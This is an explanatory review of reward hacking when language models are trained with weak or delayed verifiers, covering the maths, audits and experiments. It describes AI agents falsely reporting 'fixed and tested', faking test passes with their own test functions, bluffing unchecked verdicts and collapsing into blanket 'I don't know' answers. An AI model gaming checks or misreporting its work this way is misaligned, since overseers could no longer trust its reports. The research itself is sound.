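# Reward signals that drift from the truth when success is reported late or cannot be checked

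## What does it mean for a reward to drift from the truth?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Researchers long used the method mostly for games and robots, and developers now also use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Ideally, the score would come from checking the result directly. That is often too expensive or too slow, so developers use a substitute, such as a quick rating or the system's own account of what it did. The reward has drifted from the truth when the score rises but the result stays the same or gets worse, which can happen with any such substitute.

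Suppose an agent has to fix a broken program. An agent here is a language model that can open files, edit code and run commands as well as write text. When the agent stops, it sends a message. It gets a reward of 1 if the message reads "fixed and tested" and 0 if it reads anything else, and nobody runs the program to check.

This example is exaggerated, but it has all the parts. The agent's policy is how likely it is to take each possible action in each situation. The true outcome is what the developers want, a program that works, and whether it works doesn't depend on anyone checking. The 1 or 0 that training uses instead is a proxy reward. The verifier, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides which work earns the reward. Here it is a line of code that searches a message for three words. If the agent sends those words while the program is still broken, the agent has made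 a false success report.

### How training changes the policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, boils the process down to a short cycle. Sample several answers to each question, adjust the model towards the ones that scored well, and repeat. "Well" usually means better than average. In one common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, each answer competes only with the other answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, give the formula, which (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) is

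advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the same bug. Two fix it and report "fixed and tested", three fail but report the same thing, and three fail and admit it. The five attempts that report success get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, for an average of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each of the five has an advantage of about +0.77, and each of the three has about −1.29. Training therefore reinforces the false reports as strongly as the real repairs and discourages the agent from admitting failure. If every attempt eventually reports "fixed and tested", the developers see a perfect score, but all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the attempts provide no further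 training signal.

This arithmetic does not require a wish to deceive. A few attempts happened to contain a false claim, and the training multiplied them. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes early learning systems as finding their high-scoring tricks more or less by accident. Rogero also retells an episode at OpenAI that is hard to read as scheming. The company built a scoring model to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality, and that model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The chatbots learned to mention goblins, and so did further models that OpenAI trained on their outputs. Rogero does document some recent models that write out a plan to fool a test before they carry it out, so some sort of intent may play a part later.

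This is usually called reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not achieve the true outcome. Formal definitions also exist, but this plain one is enough to see how reward hacking can arise under the two main ways of training language models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exists because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. In the recipe that Lambert describes, developers start with a model that can follow instructions and ask people which of its answers they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning because it can rate far more of them than people could. If a user asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, for example, the reward model has to score qualities like clarity and helpfulness without an answer key. Its score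 is a proxy for people's ratings, which are themselves a proxy for real usefulness. In Lambert's view, even a nearly perfect reward model would at best correlate with how well a chatbot serves its users. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits how far the model being trained can optimize for the score.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automated check. A program compares a solution's final number with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert, who was on the team that coined the term, recalls that they first planned to call it reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards. They dropped that name because a check can exist without a single true answer, since many different programs can pass the same test. The distinction matters because, although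 RLVR partly deserves its reputation for being hard to game, its rewards are only as good as what the program checks.

### Checking in full, in part, late or never

Lambert's example of a verifiable task is adding up all the prime numbers below 20, which gives 77. A program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77 and assigns the reward. This is close to the best case for checking, because the check is immediate and complete.

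Even so, "in full" applies only to the number. If the developers also want sound reasoning, rewarding a correct 77 reached through flawed steps is a mistake, as Gupta and Joshi point out. The comparison can also fail, since a crude checker may not treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the correct answer.

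Lambert gives the example of a function that should return any given Fibonacci number. Three tests check that it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and 55 for input 10. A correct function passes, but so would one that contained those three answers and returned nonsense for every other input. The verifier gives its result immediately but checks only part of the function's behavior. More tests would narrow the gap, but *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which is generally optimistic about flawed checks, acknowledges that a finite set of tests cannot establish that a program is correct on every input. The same problem occurs in SWE-bench Verified, a popular collection of real software repairs, each with its own tests. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker searched for repairs already known to be wrong and, on 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled, found one that passed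 the tests.

Some work cannot be judged as soon as it is finished. If an engineer asks a coding assistant to reorganise a module, the engineer finds out whether the result is any good when trying to use it. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, used such delayed verdicts for training in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team collected conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and had a judge model (a language model acting as verifier) read each of the engineers' replies for what it implied about the previous round of work. "No, revert it" is a clear verdict, but most replies were much less clear. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0 percent were negative, 3.5 percent were positive and 76.6 percent were neutral. An engineer who moves on to the next request may be satisfied, or may not have looked at the work yet. A fault that takes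 a month to appear would leave no trace in the conversation.

Some facts never affect the reward. Suppose the agent claims that it tested the program, but nobody kept a record of the commands it ran. Someone may find out next week whether the program works, but no one can find out whether the agent tested it. The claim is still either true or false, but no verifier can reward it only if it is true.

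Weak verification is checking that is partial, late, error-prone or absent, so that some failed work earns a reward. An accepted error is a response that earns its reward although it fails the task. The same task can be checked well or badly, depending on what the developers set up around it. In the running example, checking is partial if the developers run a few tests on the repaired program, and late if they wait for customers to complain.

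### A fixed score and a moving one

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case of a score that failed to measure what it was meant to. The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

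The rule for awarding points stayed the same throughout training, but the policy moved from ordinary play to the one part of the game where points had nothing to do with racing. This is drift under a fixed score, and it is the situation Goodhart's law describes. Lambert quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the message "fixed and tested" is decent evidence that a program works before anyone trains on it, but it stops being evidence once it is the only thing rewarded.

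Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The boat agent had learned a lasting skill at scoring points without memorising anything, and more practice or new racecourses with the same kind of targets would not obviously have helped.

A verifier's error rate depends on the answers it checks. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a verifier that also accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one. The tolerance stayed fixed, but the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted rose to nearly 100 percent by about the fiftieth step of training, because the models' wrong answers had moved inside the tolerance. An audit before training would have underestimated the verifier's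 later error rate.

The scorer can also change. The clearest example is training without an answer key, where the model answers each question many times and the majority answer counts as correct. The answers used for scoring therefore change as the model does. In one such run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. A judge model can also change if its developers update it or train it alongside the agent.

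Changing how a model is scored can be useful. The Qwen Team argue in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays useful as a model grows more capable, so developers should keep rebuilding the verifier. In their own training runs on software repair, an automated reviewer periodically read a sample of the agent's recent work, looking for new shortcuts, such as searching the internet for the original fix. The team added recurring shortcuts to a list of behaviours that a monitor penalised. This approach seems sound, though the list can only contain tricks that the reviewer noticed. Changing the verifier also makes it harder to use the reward to track progress, since the score may change because of the agent's work or the new scoring.

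### Errors that average out and errors an agent can aim for

All verifiers make mistakes, and many of the mistakes do surprisingly little harm. The harm depends mostly on whether the agent can cause the mistakes.

In the eight attempts at the bug, the verifier rewarded both real repairs and three of the six failures. A different verifier could have the same error rate but reward every real repair and toss a coin for each failure. A real repair would then earn 1 and a failure 0.5 on average, whatever the agent wrote in its message, so over many attempts the agent could earn more only by repairing more programs. The random errors would weaken the training signal, but it would still favor real repairs. With the original verifier, which reads the message, the agent can raise a failed attempt's chance of reward from one half to certainty by adding three words.

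The index *J* is the share of good work that a verifier accepts (the true positive rate) minus the share of failed work that it accepts (the false positive rate). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains that *J* measures how far the verifier's decisions are from random guessing. Gupta and Joshi show that random errors multiply the learning signal by *J*. The coin-tossing verifier has a *J* of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training should go at roughly half speed. At *J* = 0 the reward carries no information, and below zero training favours failed work. The verifier that reads messages also starts with a *J* of 0.5, so measuring *J* at the start would not distinguish the two. But once every message claims success, it accepts all the work, good and bad, and its *J* falls to zero.

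Experiments mostly support the distinction between random and persistent errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Lv and colleagues in which a model learned mathematics with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions. It scored 72.02 percent on a standard test, against 75.85 percent with clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, though by the arithmetic this should at worst have slowed learning. Random errors can also lower the final result when training time is limited, so they may average out but are not certain to. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, whose results are reassuring, drew its artificial errors afresh each time a question came round. It notes that such experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots, which a model can learn because they are the same every time.

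Egashira and colleagues deliberately planted blind spots in the verifier for an arithmetic task. In one version, it accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models began to write what looked like Python code, followed by a block of "output" containing an arbitrary number, as though they had run a program. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean verifier. The results show that a single verifier error can reduce accuracy to almost zero if a model can learn to trigger it. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the blind spot and the task was narrow.

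This kind of error affects training only if the agent produces the behaviour that fools the verifier, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Some planted blind spots in these experiments did no lasting damage for that reason. But any language model can write "Fixed and tested" on its first attempt, so training can reinforce that phrase if it fools the verifier.

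## When does a false report of success pay better than honest work?

Whether training reinforces the phrase depends on what honest work would have earned. Suppose the repair agent can send "fixed and tested", which nobody checks and which always earns a reward of *b*. Or it can submit its repair for a full check, which earns *r* if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. If a fraction *p* of its repairs work, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so the false report earns more whenever *b* is greater than *pr*.

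Suppose a false report earns *b* = 1 and an honest repair works with probability *p* = 0.6. If a working repair earns *r* = 1.5, an honest attempt earns 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 on average, which is less than the false report earns. If *r* = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.2, which is more. The break-even point is *r* = *b*/*p*, or about 1.67. On harder bugs, where only 30 percent of repairs work, *r* would have to exceed 3.33, so a reward of 2, which favors honesty on the easier bugs, would favor lying.

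The training step makes this comparison, so the agent doesn't have to. Suppose that, in ten tries at one bug, five make the false report and five submit a repair, of which three work. With *r* = 1.5, the ten rewards average 0.95. Each false report is 0.05 above average, each working repair is 0.55 above and each failed repair is 0.95 below. (Like some versions of the algorithm, this calculation doesn't divide these advantages by the standard deviation.) The working repairs are reinforced most strongly, but the five repairs together average 0.05 below the group average, so submitting a repair becomes less likely. With *r* = 2, they average 0.1 above it, so submitting a repair becomes more likely.

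### Audits and fines

If audits catch 30 percent of false reports, and each one caught loses its reward and incurs a penalty of 1, a false report earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 on average. Honest work earns clearly more than that at *r* = 1.5, and still earns more at *r* = 1. Without the penalty, a false report would earn 0.7 on average, which is more than honest work earns at *r* = 1.

In theory, rare audits with heavy fines work just as well. Catching 5 percent of false reports and fining each one 11 gives the same average of 0.4. Economists also study this trade-off between audit frequency and fine size in human institutions. Rare audits are less reliable in training, where the result also depends on which answers are audited.

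Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a small language model on programming problems that it could appear to pass by writing its own test function. A passing answer scored 3.5, and a failing answer that compiled scored 0.5. An audit ran the real tests, and any fake pass it caught scored −2.5. When the audit covered a random third of the passing answers, a fake pass still scored about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. By this arithmetic, honest work would score higher on average only on problems that the model could solve more than about a third of the time.

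Fakes made up about a quarter of the answers at the start. With audits of randomly chosen groups of answers, that share rose to between 36 and 52 percent, close to the 53 percent with no audits. Spending the same budget on the groups with the fewest passing answers almost eliminated fakes within about ten steps in all three runs. Each answer is scored against the others in its group, so catching a lone fake removes far more encouragement than catching one among many passes. In a group of 16, a lone fake pass has an advantage of 3.75, while a fake alongside eleven other passes has an advantage of only 0.56.

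The penalty mattered as much as the choice of which groups to audit. When a caught fake scored 0.5, like any other failure, auditing the low-pass groups left fakes at 46 percent. If every pass in a group is fake and audits catch them all, all the scores become equal and the model learns nothing from that group. A penalty gives the fakes negative advantages, so training makes them less likely. But very large penalties didn't make up for scarce audits. In a run that audited a tenth of the passes and scored each caught fake at −11.5, faking fell for a while and then returned. The experiments used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues assumed that audits are always right. Besides changing the rewards, audits can reveal failures that the verifier misses.

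### Paying for an admitted failure

Developers could also give the agent a reward, *c*, for saying "I could not fix it". An agent that submits its working repairs and admits its failures then earns *pr* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With *p* = 0.6, *r* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.4, that is 0.9 + 0.16 = 1.06, slightly more than the 1 it could earn by always making the false report.

An agent that can tell when its repair has failed has a third policy. It can submit the good repairs and lie about the bad ones, which earns 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3. Once a repair has failed, admitting it earns 0.4 and lying earns 1. To make honesty the better choice, an admission has to earn more than a false report, which requires a large reward for admissions unless something else makes lying less profitable. With the audits described above, a false report earns 0.4, so *c* = 0.5 would be enough.

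Often the agent can't tell whether it has failed, and then rewarding admissions of failure also rewards giving up. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, giving up earns more on average whenever *c* is greater than *p*. Developers sometimes want this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time breaks even, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

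A model may give up on everything before it has learned what it can do. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on mazes where it could look for the exit and earn a reward of 1, or walk to an easily reached safe square and earn a smaller reward, *c*. At every value of *c* they tried from 0.3 upwards, ordinary training soon produced an agent that always went to the safe square. At 0.1, the agent almost stopped using it. A small language model trained on mathematics with *c* = 0.4 ended up answering none of its training problems. They found that training could work if *c* stayed below the agent's current success rate, which is low at the start, when the agent most needs to practice.

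A collapse like this is hard to reverse because an agent that nearly always gives up produces almost no attempts to reinforce. Arora and colleagues got round this by changing what training maximizes, from the average reward to

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(probability of avoiding an error).

The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the incentive to return to solving problems doesn't fade. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The experiments did not include coding agents.

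When training doesn't reward a model for admitting failure, it has little control over how often the model does so. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran the same training procedure 20 times, each time starting from a model that already reported its failures. They rewarded only correct solutions to an arithmetic puzzle. The trained models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the test puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. In smaller experiments, rewarding admissions directly could bring them back while the model still made some, but not after it had stopped, because there were none left to reinforce.

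### A verdict that tests can refute but never confirm

The comparison between *b* and *pr* can be stated before training begins, so it can be tested as a prediction. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested it in *Honesty Is a Race*, using tasks where one of two possible answers is rewarded without a check.

Their code task asks whether a short Python function is correct. A model that answers BUGGY must supply a certificate, here an input on which the function fails. For example, one function should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression, but uses (n − 2) instead of (n − 1). With first term 1, step 2 and *n* = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9, so a single test confirms the bug. No test can confirm that a function is correct, because it may still fail on an untried input. The reward was therefore *b* for CORRECT on any program, *r* for BUGGY with a valid counterexample, and 0 for BUGGY without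 one. The researchers call it a bluff when a model answers CORRECT about a buggy program, and a bluff always earns *b*.

Most of their experiments used a logic task that stands in for code and allows exact checking. Each puzzle is written in Datalog, a simple rule language, and gives some facts, some rules for deriving new facts, and a goal. The model must say whether the goal is derivable. A chain of rule applications proves that it is, and a complete list of everything derivable proves that it isn't. Since either answer can have such a certificate, it would be sensible to reward only answers that come with one. The researchers deliberately gave an unproved DERIVABLE a reward of *b* = 0.6 so that it would stand in for CORRECT.

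The remaining task used grade-school mathematics. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. Here the safe, uncheckable claim is "I don't know", and a bluff is a false claim of ignorance. Adding the penalty to all three payoffs leaves the differences between them unchanged and puts the task in the same form, with *b* equal to the penalty and *r* equal to the penalty plus 1.

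Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a control they call the lottery on the logic task, to separate the effect of checking from the effect of the payoff. The lottery ignored the certificate and gave a reward of *r* for an honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. At the start of training, an honest verdict was worth the same on average as it was with checking, but the model earned nothing extra by getting better at certificates. In the easier version of the task, the lottery rewarded 77.2 percent of valid certificates and 77.3 percent of invalid ones, so its index *J* for certificates was about zero.

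### Why the simple comparison needs an extra term

The simple comparison looks only at buggy programs, but the training data also contains correct ones, on which CORRECT is the right answer. The model uses the same word in both cases. When training teaches it to say CORRECT about correct programs, some of that push carries over to the buggy ones and helps the bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a corrected condition. A training step makes the model more honest on buggy programs when

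*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ.

Here *p̃* is the success rate of the honest attempts, weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, because a program that always gets the same verdict offers nothing to compare. The extra term is

κ = *s* × (*W*<sub>correct</sub> × gap) ÷ (*W*<sub>buggy</sub> × *b*).

Each *W* measures how uncertain the model's verdict is on that kind of program. A program the model labels BUGGY with probability *h* adds *h*(1 − *h*) to *W*, which is 0.25 when both verdicts are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The gap is how much less reward the model gets for answering BUGGY than CORRECT on a correct program, which is *b* on the code task. The factor *s* measures how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. The researchers measured *s* from the model's gradients,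 the directions in which training would change its weights.

For one of the two code models, *s* was 0.89 and the ratio of the two *W*s was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. Honest attempts would have to receive nearly twice as much reward as bluffs, on average, for honesty to rise from the first step. As the model settles on the correct programs, *W*<sub>correct</sub> shrinks, κ falls towards zero and the simple comparison applies again. The derivation is approximate, and it gives the direction of one step, not the outcome of a whole run.

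### Where honesty collapsed

The researchers measured *p* before training, then trained models at various values of *pr*/*b*, where a value of 1 should be the boundary between honesty and bluffing. They counted a run as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60 percent of the relevant test items at the end, and as collapsed if it did so on at most 20 percent. "Sharpened" models had already received extra training that rewarded only valid certificates.

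| Task and starting model | *p* before training | Nearest *pr*/*b* where every run collapsed | Nearest *pr*/*b* where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two-step, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three-step, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
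| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics, "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, though three code runs were still below 60 percent when training stopped. That is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants. The collapses could be extreme. At the harshest penalty on the mathematics task, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99 percent of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

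Some runs survived at ratios slightly below 1, and the lottery runs help to explain why. At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-step logic task, *r* was 0.737, so an honest attempt initially earned about 0.57, against 0.6 for the bluff. Honesty fell at first in all four checked runs, but the check kept rewarding better certificates, and the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. An honest attempt then earned 0.64. All four checked runs recovered, to between 68 and 85 percent honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

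The race in the title is for the model to become good enough at honest work before bluffing crowds out the attempts it would learn from. By the end, the checked models' certificates were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. Most of this improvement seems to be real, as the researchers attribute about 11 points to better work and 1 to attempting easier puzzles.

Winning from behind was possible only in a narrow band. At 0.93, one of two checked runs survived. On the three-step task at 0.92, the researchers recorded beforehand a 4 to 13 percent chance of survival for each checked run, and none of the three survived. Those three ended 20 to 47 percent honest, while the lottery runs ended at or near zero.

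### The early dip, and paying too much

Just above the threshold, honesty fell before it rose, as the extra term implies, whereas the simple comparison predicts a rise from the start. On the two-step logic task at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dropped from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent and then recovered. The dip was much worse on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that Qwen2.5-Coder identified as buggy fell from 66 percent to zero by step 30. It had climbed back to 39 percent by step 100, but a developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward had failed.

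To test this explanation, the researchers trained the same model at the same ratio on buggy programs alone, which sets κ to zero. The dip vanished, and the model called 92 percent of buggy programs buggy by step 10. But this training never rewarded a true answer of CORRECT, so the model soon called every correct program buggy too. This was a single run, though the theory predicts both effects.

The same spillover limits how much developers can reward honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that for both code models, the push towards BUGGY on buggy programs overwhelms the push towards CORRECT on correct ones above a ratio of about 2.2. After training at a ratio of 2, the models called correct programs correct 79 and 78 percent of the time, about as often as before. At 3, they did so only 45 and 52 percent of the time, down from 80 and 74. They also caught around 90 percent of the bugs, so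 a developer who measured only that would have called the training a success. Honesty on code rises from the first step only above a ratio of about 2.1, so developers have only a narrow range, from about 2.1 to 2.2, in which honesty rises from the start and the push towards BUGGY doesn't take over.

### Generous, then cut

If a better model can stay honest at a lower ratio, developers could start with a high *r* and reduce it later. They would train with the check at a ratio above 1 until the model's success rate was high enough that *pr* would still exceed *b* after the reduction.

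On the two-step task, the researchers trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate. The model stayed between 89 and 99 percent honest, whereas models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6 and 48 percent before recovering. The benefit was clearer on the three-step task, where three runs from the sharpened model never fell below 67 percent honest at a payoff where the unsharpened model fell to between 4 and 15 percent.

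When the researchers used the lottery for the generous phase instead, the success rate didn't improve, and honesty dipped to 29 percent after the cut. Honesty still ended at 83 percent, so a model may not need to pass the threshold before the cut. They tested the schedule only on the logic task, and in the three-step version the generous phase gave no reward for unproved claims. That option doesn't work for code, where the right verdict on a correct program has no certificate.

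It is unclear how much of this holds outside rewards built to produce it. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and many of the results near the threshold rest on one run. On the code task, the researchers had tests that would have exposed every bluff but chose not to use them. An ordinary test suite catches many bugs, so a bluff would be rewarded only when the suite missed the bug, and its average value would be lower than *b*. Agents in real use also choose among far more than two verdicts, on tasks whose success rates nobody has measured. Many training systems include a division by the standard deviation that these runs left out. The researchers calculate that including it would lower the threshold in their two-step model from a ratio of 1 to about 0.77, but they haven't tested this.

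### What the collapsed models still represented

A model that calls every goal derivable might have lost the ability to tell derivable goals from underivable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it could distinguish derivable from underivable puzzles with 99 percent accuracy on the two-step task. They then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

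After training, the probe still scored the derivable puzzle higher than the underivable one in 92 to 99 percent of pairs. But training had raised the scores of the underivable puzzles, so with its original cutoff the probe now labeled between 55 and 98 percent of them derivable, as the models themselves did. This suggests that the models still had the information needed for an honest answer, so "bluffing" is a fairer word than "confusion", although a probe can pick up information that a model no longer uses when it answers.

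## How do rewarded errors spread during training, and can the training record reveal them?

In those experiments, researchers could see honesty collapse because they had built the puzzles and knew every right answer. Developers who rely on a weak verifier usually have only the prompts, the responses and the rewards.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a general version of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, a "corruption function" turns the true reward for each situation into the reward the agent observes. The function may leave most rewards unchanged and replace a few with arbitrary numbers. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Going back to the shower for more data doesn't reveal the error, because the sensor fails the same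 way each time.

A strategy's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best strategy for someone who knows the true rewards. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. The robot could distrust the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

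An agent could also treat the reward as evidence of what the designers want, instead of maximizing it. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can do just as badly, even if the reward is corrupt in only a few situations and good situations are plentiful, because it still has no way to learn which rewards to distrust.

### Almost any proxy can mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when improving a proxy reward could make the true outcome worse. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the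 robot also earns a point for the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, earns 0.9 points on average and cleans 1.9 rooms. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 point and cleans one room. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable over the set of all randomized policies only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Other unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. But language models sample their responses at random, so almost any imperfect reward for them is probably hackable.

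That makes the definition a poor predictor. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking, since training may not reach the policies that the proxy misranks. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. By this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if maximizing it gives a worse true outcome than the reference policy does.

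A post called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a paper of the same name, explains geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. Each policy is represented as a point in a many-sided solid, and the proxy and true rewards as directions less than 90 degrees apart. Moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a wall, for example because the agent has stopped taking some action and can't take it less often. The policy then slides along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

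If developers knew the largest possible angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, they could stop training before the true reward might start to fall. One reader objected that real proxies tend to fail by breaking down completely in situations nobody had considered, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. This seems a serious problem for the stopping rule, because the largest angle has to account for those situations too. One of the researchers conceded that many of the quantities involved are hard to estimate.

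### The more common answer gains

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training makes accepted errors more common. They divide responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response. Let *p* be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and let *q* be the share of accepted responses that are errors. If 30 percent of responses are correct and 10 percent are accepted errors, *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.25. The average reward is *p*, so it doesn't depend on *q*.

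The simplest case has one prompt and three unrelated responses, one of each kind. The model has an adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each logit's exponential by the sum of all three exponentials. Moya and colleagues idealize training as a smooth climb in the direction that raises *p* fastest. The logits of the correct response and the accepted error then each rise at a rate of (1 − *p*) times that response's probability. Both responses earn the same reward, but the one the model produces more often gets more reinforcement.

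The difference between these two logits is the log-odds of an error against a correct response. It changes at the rate

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1).

If the correct response starts at 0.3 and the accepted error at 0.1, the rate is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.12, so the error becomes less likely relative to the correct response. If the two starting probabilities are swapped, the rate is +0.12 and the error becomes relatively more likely. The tipping point is *q* = 0.5. Because of the factor 1 − *p*, the shift slows as the verifier comes to accept nearly everything.

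In the model of random verifier errors in *Rate or Fate?*, wrong answers die out whenever the index *J* is positive, even if they were common at first. But when the verifier always accepts the same wrong answer, the outcome depends on the starting mix of answers.

A growing error share does not always mean falling correctness. In the example that starts with 0.1 correct and 0.3 accepted errors, both responses initially take probability from the rejected one. Following the equations forward, correctness rises from 10 percent to a peak of about 12.5 percent, when the acceptance rate is about 69 percent. It then falls, and is down to about 6 percent when the acceptance rate reaches 97 percent. A developer who checked correctness early would see an improvement. In general, correctness starts to fall when

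*p* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*).

The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up a larger share of accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

### What the rejected answers look like

A real model has no separate logit for each response. Its responses share parameters, so reinforcing one changes the probability of others. For this general case, Moya and colleagues show that the error share grows exactly when

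(*s*<sub>error</sub> − *s*<sub>correct</sub>) · (*s*<sub>correct</sub> − *s*<sub>rejected</sub>) + *q* × ‖*s*<sub>error</sub> − *s*<sub>correct</sub>‖² > 0.

Each *s* is the direction in which changing the parameters most increases the log probability of that group of responses. The dot product is positive when two directions broadly agree. It measures what the researchers call leakage, which is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also favors errors over correct responses. The term with *q*, which they call hack bias, is never negative and reflects the accepted errors' own contribution to the reward. In the three-response case, the leakage is −1 and the bias is 2*q*, so the tipping point is again 0.5.

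The researchers tested the condition on a small artificial problem where each response has four numerical features. On one feature, accepted errors averaged +1 and correct responses averaged −1. Between runs, they changed only where the rejected responses lay on that feature. Each run started with *p* at two-thirds and *q* at 0.3.

| Average position of rejected responses | Initial tipping point for *q* | What happened to correctness |
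|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.75 | rose throughout |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | rose, then fell |
| −1.5 | none: errors gain from any share | rose briefly, then fell |

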